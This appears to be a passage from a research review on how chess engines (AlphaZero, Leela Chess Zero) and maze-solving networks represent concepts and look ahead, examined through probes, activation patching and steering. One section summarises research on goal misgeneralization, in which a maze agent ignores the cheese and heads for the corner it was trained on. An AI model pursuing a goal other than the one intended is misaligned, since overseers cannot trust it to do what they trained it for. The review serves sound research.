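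An even cruder signal could score well, because positions with a mate threat usually also have an exposed king and active enemy pieces. A general measure of danger to the king that was right 80% of the time would score 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 without identifying any mating move. McGrath and colleagues accept that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and they explain why it is hard to separate the two by editing the board. For example, if a queen shields its own king from a rook, moving the queen out of the rook's reach also puts the king in check.

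The gradual rise through the blocks doesn't show whether the network looks ahead either. Like the DRC, this network works locally, so it needs several layers to trace a bishop's move across the board. In the first block, one pattern of activity marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appear in later blocks. By the third block, another pattern approximately counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. The network therefore computes where pieces can go, which look-ahead requires. But it would need many layers to detect a long-range threat even if it never considered the position after the move.

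McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's total evaluation were least accurate. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the black queen as still on the board because a separate search will play out the capture. AlphaZero's network seems to treat the queen as already lost.

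These errors make sense for a network that has to predict the result of the game, and they reflect a capture that has not happened yet. However, a rule such as "a queen that can be captured is worth little" would produce the same errors. The test also used only the final checkpoint, so it can't show when the ability emerged during training.

Kramnik had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy. This is also relevant to look-ahead, because tactics depend on short, forcing sequences of moves. To test his impression, the researchers played successive versions of AlphaZero against each other from ten tactical and ten quieter openings, with 100 games from each. They measured the improvement in Elo points, the standard scale of playing strength.

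| Versions compared | Gain in tactical openings | Gain in quieter openings |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | 365 points | 343 points |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | 152 points | 123 points |

McGrath and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and it is weak even by that standard. If AlphaZero learned tactics first, the gains in quieter openings should eventually overtake those in tactical ones, but they stay smaller in both comparisons. AlphaZero also used search in these games. McGrath and colleagues argue that as the policy head learns to give bad moves low probability, the same amount of search reaches further ahead. AlphaZero's play could therefore become more far-sighted even if the network itself gained no look-ahead.

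### The same concepts on smaller boards

Training AlphaZero on full-sized chess is too expensive for most research groups. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, therefore trained similar agents on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. The 4×5 agent played 25,000 training games in 100 rounds, and the 6×6 agent played 200,000 in 400. Both used Monte Carlo tree search. Hammersborg and Strümke probed each agent throughout training for material advantage, a threat to the opponent's queen, a mate threat and check.

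In the 4×5 agent, material advantage, the static concept, became decodable early, followed by the threat to the queen after about 30 rounds and the mate threat after about 50. This is the clearest sequence from static concepts to ones that involve a future move. Hammersborg and Strümke explain the order by how useful the concepts are to the agent. An agent that plays almost at random wins mostly by accident, and having more pieces makes accidental wins more likely. Knowing about a mate threat presumably helps more once the agent can act on it.

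The 6×6 agent does not follow this order. Probes could detect material advantage and mate threats before the agent had trained. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the agent's larger size and its skip connections, which carry information about the board through the network. An untrained network has learned nothing about mate, so its activations must contain enough information about the pieces for a probe to make a fair guess. This is direct evidence that a probe can detect mate threats in a network that has not learned to look ahead. The untrained network is a more useful baseline in AlphaZero, where many scores start low and rise during training.

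The 4×5 agent represents check only weakly throughout training, yet it draws almost every game against itself, which is the correct result with best play. It evidently avoids losing without a strong linear representation of this basic concept. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that check matters less to this agent because the small board limits the range of moves.

Their paper also defines a mate threat inconsistently. A table of definitions describes it as an available checkmate, but the captions to the results describe it as a mate that the opponent could deliver. An agent needs to recognise the first to win at once and the second to defend. These abilities could develop at different times, so the figure of 50 rounds is hard to compare with AlphaZero's timeline. With one agent on each board, it is also unclear whether the different orders come from board size, network design or chance.

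### Concepts taken from AlphaZero's own search

All these probes test for concepts that people had already named. McGrath and colleagues found that most probe scores level off or fall in the second half of the network, and they could not explain most of the activity there. If the network represents sequences of moves, it may do so in those later blocks, in a form that matches no standard chess concept.

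Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts without naming them first. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker lines that it also explored. For each comparison, they sought a direction *v* in the network's activations that was as sparse as possible and satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every move *t* along the line,

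where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a weaker one. If the better line consistently brings a player's pieces into more active positions, for example, *v* might measure piece activity. They also reversed the inequality to find things that the better line avoids.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts. The method is thus closer to planning than a probe for material is, but it does not show that the network plans. The search makes each move on the board and gives the network the resulting position, so *z*⁺(5) describes the network's current input, even though that position is five moves past the one where the search began. A direction that reflects a good plan could therefore be an ordinary static feature that increases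 as the search carries the plan out. Finding look-ahead inside the network would require decoding the later moves from its activations at the first position.

For each concept, Schut and colleagues collected positions that strongly expressed it and picked an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero to serve as a student. They used the latest checkpoint that preferred the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained this student to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

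The students improved much more on a concept when they trained on examples of it than when they trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play. This suggests that the earlier network already had most of the features it needed and mainly lacked the right examples. If so, a new skill could appear quickly late in training because its components had already formed gradually.

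The selection of concepts limits that conclusion. The requirement for a suitable student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and a novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Schut and colleagues also started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, because they wanted advanced ideas that people might not know. They therefore selected for concepts that were teachable and learned late in training, which cannot show how most of AlphaZero's knowledge developed.

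Schut and colleagues' method allows a stronger test of whether the network uses a concept. They added concept directions to the final network's activations while it solved puzzles on known strategic themes. At a suitable strength, this made the network choose a correct move more often, especially for concepts that had scored well on new positions. McGrath and colleagues report no comparable intervention for mate threats at any checkpoint. Strengthening or removing the mate-threat direction at successive checkpoints would show when it first affected the choice of a defensive move, although a pattern-matching rule could produce the same effect.

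## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero, and when it is overridden

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero represents future moves when its input shows only the current position. They studied the engine's network without its tree search. The network plays well by itself, and a bot using a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

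Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each piece of text, and Leela's network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads move information between squares. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. An attention head can connect any two squares in one layer, whereas a DRC's filters reach only neighbouring squares.

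The policy head scores each move from the network's final activations at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares they involve.

### One sacrifice, three tests

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White's only winning move is moving a knight to g6. Black must capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's arrival on h4 should help it choose the knight move.

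The researchers first test the network with activation patching. They run it on the original board and on a slightly altered one. They then rerun the original, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the best move becomes much less likely, that square held information the network needed.

The alteration must spoil the best move for a reason that simple heuristics would miss. For each puzzle, the researchers generated many small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% but hardly affected a much weaker network. In the example, the change is on h6, on the same file as h4, so it probably decides whether the rook's check is mate.

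The researchers measure the effect of patching in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer and g6 in a late one. The same pattern holds on average over all their puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

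Some part of the network must carry this information from h4 to g6, where the policy head can use it. When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight is the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting this one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together has much less effect. In most puzzles, however, zeroing the single weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must often have other support for the correct move.

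Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose weights follow the moves of particular pieces: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. These heads could help the network work out what a piece would do after a future move. To test this, they cut the connections leading out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

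This test included only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, which excludes the puzzle with mate on h4. In that puzzle, the intervention would cut the connections from h4 in the rook heads, which should stop the network from detecting that the rook gives mate.

The third test uses a probe to read the future move directly. Given the landing square *t* of the first move, the probe scores every square *y* as a landing square for the third:

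score(*y*) = (*U* *z*(*y*)) · (*V* *z*(*t*)) + *c*.

*z* is the list of activations at a square, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. In the example, *t* is g6 and the probe should give h4 the highest score. The probe picks the right square in 92% of puzzles when it uses activations from after layer 12. The same kind of probe reaches 15% on a network with random weights, and guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time.

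The result for the random network shows that the probe cannot solve the puzzles by itself. This control is important because *U* and *V* together contain 49,152 weights, about 300 times as many as the smallest probes of Bush and colleagues. The control does not show whether the trained network stores the move itself or only general chess features from which the probe can infer it. The interventions reduce this doubt, because they show that the network's choice depends on what it stores at the same square.

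### How the choice of puzzles affects the result

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A small Leela network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of no more than 10%.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
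- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Most of the others were easy enough for the small network to solve. The tests therefore show that look-ahead occurs in some difficult positions, but not how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on it.

The first condition was meant to remove puzzles that heuristics could solve, but it does so imperfectly. The full network has 109 million weights, about 280 times as many as the small network's 390,000, so it might solve some of the remaining puzzles with heuristics that the small network is too small to learn.

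The other two conditions help explain the probe's high score. The researchers could look for the correct third move only where the network was going to play it, and no probe could predict that move reliably if the opponent had several good replies. The 92% therefore applies to nearly forced lines that the network solves. The score would probably be lower in open positions with many reasonable continuations.

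The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects are generally weaker in the remaining 17%. There, removing the weight that links the third move to the first in L12H12 has less effect than removing the head's other weights. The clearest mechanism in the study may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

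### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeats these tests on longer puzzles, sorted by which moves land on the same square. A puzzle like the sacrifice on g6 has the pattern 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. L12H12 matters most for this pattern. When all three moves land on different squares, or the player recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply, no single head has a strong effect.

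The network also handles lines that end in checkmate differently from other lines. L12H12 plays a larger part in them, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active in longer lines that do not end in mate.

Cruz found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both sides' moves, which is the player's own fourth. The signal weakens with distance. Patching the landing square of the fifth move has a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect is small for the seventh move, and the probe does only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

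Leela seems to use some of the same mechanisms to look different numbers of moves ahead. When the opponent captures a piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, that square tends to matter a great deal, whether the player's move is the third or the fifth in the line. This makes the mechanism look less like a memorised response to one kind of position, though it could still be a general pattern-matching rule. Several patterns don't fit this account, and the evidence for the seventh move is mixed.

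Probes can read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the activations at the squares where those moves land has no significant direct effect. This is surprising, because whether a sacrifice works depends on the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter much. They also point out that removing the opponent's best reply would not make the player's first move any worse, so patching might miss the network's use of that reply.

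To find out whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted each line's continuation with high confidence. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

Suppose the network is undecided between a knight move that depends on a later move to h4 and a queen move that depends on a later move to b7. Cruz found that, in positions like this, patching the square equivalent to b7 often makes the knight move more likely, and vice versa. The network therefore seems to represent both continuations at once, with each supporting its own first move.

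This is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the queen move's probability raises the knight move's. L12H12 also appears to carry information within each line but not between them. The lines may compete only when the policy head turns their scores into probabilities. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each pattern that Cruz plots.

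### The case against learned search

A network like Leela's could work as a large collection of heuristics. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks built this way mostly add up the results of many shallow computations.

The sacrifice on g6 may have an explanation of this kind. Training may have included many positions in which a knight sacrifice opened a file next to the enemy king and a rook then gave mate on that file. The network could have learned to mark the rook's landing square whenever this pattern appeared, and to favour the sacrifice when that square was marked. Such a network would probably pass the patching, attention and probing tests. It would be looking ahead, but without calculating that the line leads to mate.

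The test on the piece-movement heads is the best evidence against such a simple account, because it suggests that the network uses information about what the moved piece would do from its new square. But the test covers only the consequences of one move in one line of play.

Jenner and colleagues do not claim to have found search. They say they did not test whether the network compares several lines and cannot describe its algorithm precisely. Cruz reports that the network does consider several sequences, but concedes that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The results depend strongly on the type of puzzle, which favours the more cautious reading. A general search procedure should not need one head for sacrifices that lead to mate and another for those that don't, whereas a collection of specialised rules could easily be divided that way.

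The network also has only 15 layers to choose a move, so it can't examine hundreds of positions one after another as Leela's tree search does, though it could extend a few short lines in parallel. There is strong evidence for look-ahead in selected positions, but the evidence for search comes mainly from Cruz's small set of undecided puzzles.

### Correct moves that disappear in the last layers

Cruz noticed that L12H12 often carries information along the correct line even in puzzles where the network chooses another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied such failures on a large scale in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026).

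They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps that the policy head depends on, and fed the result to the policy head. This gave move probabilities for individual puzzles and let them play the layers against one another in a tournament. The table shows some of the tournament ratings and the probabilities of three moves in one puzzle.

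| Network read after | Playing strength (Elo) | Queen takes on f1 | Queen takes on h2 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 46% | 24% | under 1% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66% | 24% | under 1% |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 60% | 23% | under 1% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88% | 3% | under 1% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 31% | 3% | 2% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2268 | 6% | under 1% | 37% |

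The correct move, capturing on f1, forces mate on the player's next turn. Every other move leaves the player losing. The network gives the correct move 88% probability after layer 12, but its final choice is the quiet retreat to c8.

The early layers probably favour the correct move because they favour queen captures in general, not because of look-ahead. They also give nearly a quarter of the probability to taking on h2, which loses. Only layer 12, which contains L12H12, clearly separates the two captures.

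Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They also required the final network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played, so the network can complete these lines even though it fails to start them.

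The forgotten solutions are mostly aggressive: 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and 76.9% begin with a check. The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. In nearly half the puzzles, the correct line ends in checkmate, often on the player's second move.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the key weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, as it had in solved ones. The probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones in their own replication. The network therefore still looks ahead on forgotten puzzles, although the causal effects are somewhat smaller.

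The mate on f1 shows how look-ahead and heuristics can act on the same decision. Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowers the final probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of about 1.8 in log odds, so look-ahead still supports the move in the final output. But between layer 12 and the output, the correct move's log odds fall from about +2.0 to −2.8, a drop of 4.8. Contributions do not simply add up in such a network, but the last two layers clearly lower the move's odds more than this one connection raises them.

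These moves also have support besides look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues examined forgotten puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice one layer before the end. Cutting the key weight displaced the correct move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, the move stayed on top, perhaps because other heads also looked ahead or because a heuristic favoured the same capture or check.

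In the position before the capture on f1, the network's value head gives the player a 96% chance of losing. If researchers make the capture and run the network again, it gives a 99.8% chance of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one. A program that tried each move and compared the value head's ratings of the resulting positions would therefore usually avoid the mistake. The network's internal look-ahead is evidently much less reliable in these puzzles than even this one-move search.

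### Steering the network away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the correct moves. They measured how each layer's move choices would affect features such as king safety, as scored by Stockfish, the engine whose concepts McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero. For a feature *c*, a layer's preference is

preference = Σ π(*m*) · Δ*c*(*m*),

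where π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m* and Δ*c*(*m*) is how much the move changes the feature. For example, if a layer gives 80% to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 20% to one that removes 30, its preference is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2. In ordinary games, the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

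To test whether this preference causes the failures, the researchers found the direction in the activations that strengthens it, then pushed the activations the opposite way at all 64 squares. The most effective version, applied after layer 13, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the strength.

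Random directions worked much less well, so the result does not come from just disturbing the network. The 71.7% still needs careful interpretation, because the solution to 98.3% of forgotten puzzles begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Steering might therefore help simply by making such aggressive moves more likely, whether or not the network had looked ahead. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no forgotten solution to recover.

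Sandmann and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing 31 Stockfish features. Features that distinguish captures, checks and similar moves more sharply tend to recover more puzzles, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. Three of the four safety features, including the opponent's threats, recover more puzzles than this correlation predicts. The preference for safe play is therefore a major cause of the failures, but the experiment does not show that look-ahead had found the correct move in all 71.7% of cases.

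### What the training target would have rewarded

Training on the forgotten puzzles would have rewarded the solution rather than the safe move. The policy head learns to match the visit counts of a tree search, and that search almost always favors the solution. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on each forgotten puzzle with the settings used to produce the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles.

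This reconstruction is slightly inexact because the network learned from searches that an earlier network had guided, whereas Sandmann and colleagues used the finished one. The original visit counts could have differed somewhat, but the margin is so large that most of the targets would probably still have favoured the correct move.

The training loss helps to explain how the override could survive. For each position, the loss is

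−Σ target(*m*) · ln π(*m*),

which is low when the network gives high probability to the moves that the search visited most. The table compares the average loss of the final output with that of the layer before it.

| Puzzles | Loss one layer before the end | Loss at the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1.026 | 0.523 |
| Forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 |

The last layer lowers the loss by about 0.50 on solved puzzles and raises it by about 0.51 on forgotten ones. If training contained only these two kinds of position, the last layer would reduce the average loss as long as forgotten puzzles made up slightly less than half of the positions, or fewer. Their share in real self-play games is probably far lower, because most positions contain no winning sacrifice. A general preference for safety can therefore improve the network on average while making it fail these puzzles. Training would still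 reward learning the exceptions, but they would come up too rarely for the network to learn them all.

Leela's search corrects most of the mistakes when the engine plays normally. With a limit of eight positions, Leela plays the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 800, in 97.8%. With enough visits, the value head's evaluations outweigh the higher probability that the policy head assigns to a safe move.

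### Progress through the layers is not progress through training

The tournament ratings compare playing strength across layers, not over training, so they don't show whether Leela learned heuristics before look-ahead. Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until about layer 10 and then climbs steeply, which resembles a learning curve. The early layers favour greedy captures, much as AlphaZero learned about material before king safety during training.

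The ratings don't show the order in which abilities developed during training, because all the layers come from the same finished network. Training adjusted the layers together, and the early ones learned to supply useful information to the later ones, not to choose moves. A network saved early in training would have 15 poorly adjusted layers, and its last layer might already contain a crude form of look-ahead. Similarly, the preference for safe play acts after look-ahead within a single pass, but it could have developed first during training.

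Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all examine finished networks, and none reports an analysis of checkpoints from a training run. Sandmann and colleagues came closest when they applied the logit lens to four other public Leela networks of various sizes and generations, and found forgotten puzzles in all four. But these are separate networks rather than successive versions of one, and they did not repeat the tests for look-ahead on them.

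The missing experiment seems feasible. This version of Leela learned from stored search results, and its training data carry an open licence. Researchers could train a smaller network on such data several times with different random seeds, save frequent checkpoints and run four measurements on each:

- how accurately a new probe finds the third move, compared with a probe on the untrained network;
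- how much the correct move loses when they patch the third move's landing square;
- how much it loses when they cut the attention weights that link that square to the first move's;
- how often the correct move appears in a middle layer and disappears from the output.

Researchers studying Leela's training checkpoints would need to choose puzzles without using the final network's answers, since selecting only those it solves would hide abilities that appeared and then faded. They would also have to identify the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, as with the DRC's path channels.

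Each puzzle should also be paired with a nearly identical position in which the sacrifice fails, for example because an extra pawn blocks the rook's file. A network relying on a crude pattern would sacrifice the knight in both. If the network began to tell the two positions apart at the same time as the third move's landing square began to affect its choice, look-ahead would be the likely reason. If it could tell them apart much earlier, the first improvement would have to come from heuristics.

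The same checkpoints would show when the override formed. If early versions solved some of the puzzles whose solutions the final network finds but then overrides, the preference for safe play must have grown stronger after the network learned to find those moves. If no version ever solved them, look-ahead may have developed after the preference for safe play and never become strong enough to overcome it.

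## Maze solvers: goal-seeking, path-finding and what training reveals about each

Mazes are easier than Sokoban levels because an agent can always back out of a wrong turn. Most of the mazes in the studies below also have no loops, so only one route joins any two squares and a solver never has to compare routes. A person can reach every part of such a maze without foresight by keeping one hand on the wall. Solving mazes is therefore weaker evidence of planning than solving Sokoban levels.

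The simplicity is also an advantage because researchers can write down the procedures that would solve a maze and check whether a network's successes and mistakes match one of them. They have done this with agents trained on reward, transformers that write out a route as text, and recurrent networks that mark the route on a picture. Only one of the studies discussed here follows its networks through training, and those networks are transformers.

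### An agent that heads for the cheese or for the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later put it in random places, the agent could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

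They also trained agents with the cheese scattered over a larger region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but agents kept some tendency to head for the corner until the region was quite large. These were separate agents, so the comparison cannot show whether any one of them learned about the corner before the cheese.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these agents, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, and the paper covers only the network after training.

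The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. To find out what determined the outcome, they tried to predict it from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

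| Information used | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always predict the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without the steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |

An agent that chose by the length of its route to the cheese should care mostly about the number of steps, because of discounting. Yet leaving out the number of steps makes the prediction only half a point worse. Steps may still matter more than this result suggests, because a cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line, so either distance can largely replace the other in the prediction. Mini and colleagues also show two mazes with the same straight-line distances, and the agent is far less likely to go for the cheese in the one with the longer walk. They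 suspect that both kinds of distance affect the choice.

### Moving the goal

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that are most active where the cheese is. They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the position of the cheese.

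A broader version of the test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the probabilities of the agent's moves changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. The gap is probably small partly because many squares lie in corridors, where the sensible next step is the same for many cheese positions.

The channels also let the researchers redirect the agent. They set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect with

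score = (π(*a*₁) · π(*a*₂) · … · π(*a*ₜ))^(1/*t*),

where π(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that the agent takes step *i* of the direct route to the chosen square. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers sound higher than they are. With a probability of 0.695 at each step, the agent would walk a ten-step route without a detour only 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

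None of this shows that the network computes a path. Suppose the left passage at a fork leads towards the cheese but ends at a wall, while the right passage leads away at first and then bends round to the cheese. A network that computes the path goes right, while one that only steers towards the cheese goes left. Both would change course if researchers moved the mark that stands for the cheese. Bush and colleagues' edits in Sokoban are more informative because they changed the squares along the route without moving the boxes or targets.

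There is some indirect evidence that the agent has learned about routes. Its network has no memory, so if it took a wrong branch and came back to the fork, it would receive much the same picture and assign much the same probabilities to each move. To reach the corner reliably, it must choose correctly at most forks from the picture alone. But it may have learned this only for routes to the corner, where all its rewards were. That would explain why the edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner.

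Testing the agent in mazes with misleading forks could distinguish between the two explanations, especially if the cheese were placed in many different locations. Repeating the test at successive checkpoints would show whether the agent learned to head up and to the right before it learned to take account of the walls.

### Transformers that write out a route

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave their networks mazes as text. Each text lists the pairs of connected squares in random order, then the start and the target, and finally the shortest route, square by square. The networks learn to predict the next item, as a language model does. They learn only by imitating correct routes, with no reward for reaching the target. When tested, they receive everything up to the beginning of the route and write the rest.

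The study focuses on two transformers. "Hallway" has about 1.2 million weights and was trained only on mazes without forks. "Jirpy" has about 9.6 million and was trained on mazes with many forks. The table shows how both performed on new 6×6 mazes with forks and no loops.

| Result | Hallway | Jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Route never passes through a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
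| Route ends at the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| First step correct | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| Random step between the endpoints correct | 92.2% | 99.2% |

Hallway nearly always finishes at the target, but in most mazes it goes through a wall on the way. It has learned that routes end at the target without learning how to find a valid route. About three-quarters of Jirpy's failures begin with a wrong first step, if the figures come from the same mazes. Planning would help most at this step, because the network may have to choose a branch whose end is many squares away. Jirpy gets the first step right about 20 percentage points more often than Hallway.

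Jirpy's skill depends heavily on maze size. It still ends at the target in 98.4% of 7×7 mazes, but it gets the whole route right in only 29.3%.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained probes to read the maze from Jirpy's activations at a single item, the marker that opens the route. A separate probe for each side of each square predicts whether that side has a wall. In the best transformers they trained, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, usually with activations from an early layer. Even without the activations, always predicting a wall at the outer edge and an opening elsewhere would be right 65% of the time in a loop-free 6×6 maze, where 24 of the 144 sides are outer walls and 70 of the rest are open.

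The probes show that the network has a map of the maze. Like the material balance represented in AlphaZero's network, this map describes the present and doesn't contain the sequence of future moves that a plan requires.

### Changing the map

A later study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), shows that transformers use such a map to choose a route. It examined two larger networks, with about 19 million weights each, that solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In the text, a semicolon follows each pair of connected squares, and attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two squares to that semicolon. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at the semicolons into features. In one network, they found a separate feature for nearly every connection in the maze.

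Switching on the feature for a connection that did not exist often made the network write a route straight through the wall. The second network represents each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one general. Switching on the specific feature worked in 35% of cases.

Switching off a feature to close a passage worked less well. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection exists than on the absence of such signs. Later layers may also still be able to read the connection from its two squares, which remain in the text. In the second network, every attempt to close a passage failed because the test mazes had more connections than its training mazes, and it couldn't solve them even before the intervention.

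These results go further than the redirected cheese, because the target stays in place and only the route to it changes. They don't show whether the network works out the route before its first step or chooses each square as it reaches it. Researchers could test this by opening a passage far from the start that makes a different first step correct. If the network changed its first step, it would be using information about a later part of the route. Sorting the existing interventions by the distance between the start and the new passage might already answer this.

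### When the map forms

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained new probes at successive checkpoints of Hallway and Jirpy. Only Jirpy developed a clear map, which improved fastest when the network's performance rose most sharply. They compare this to grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples suddenly improves during training. A workshop version of the study, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), likewise reports that the map forms during a sharp rise in performance on new mazes.

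Ivanitskiy and colleagues plot the curves but don't state in the text when the rise began, how long it took or how much accuracy changed, so "sharp" could describe anything from a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints to a steep slope over many. As with the Sokoban agent, the shared timing is also weak evidence of cause, and they themselves call it suggestive but incomplete.

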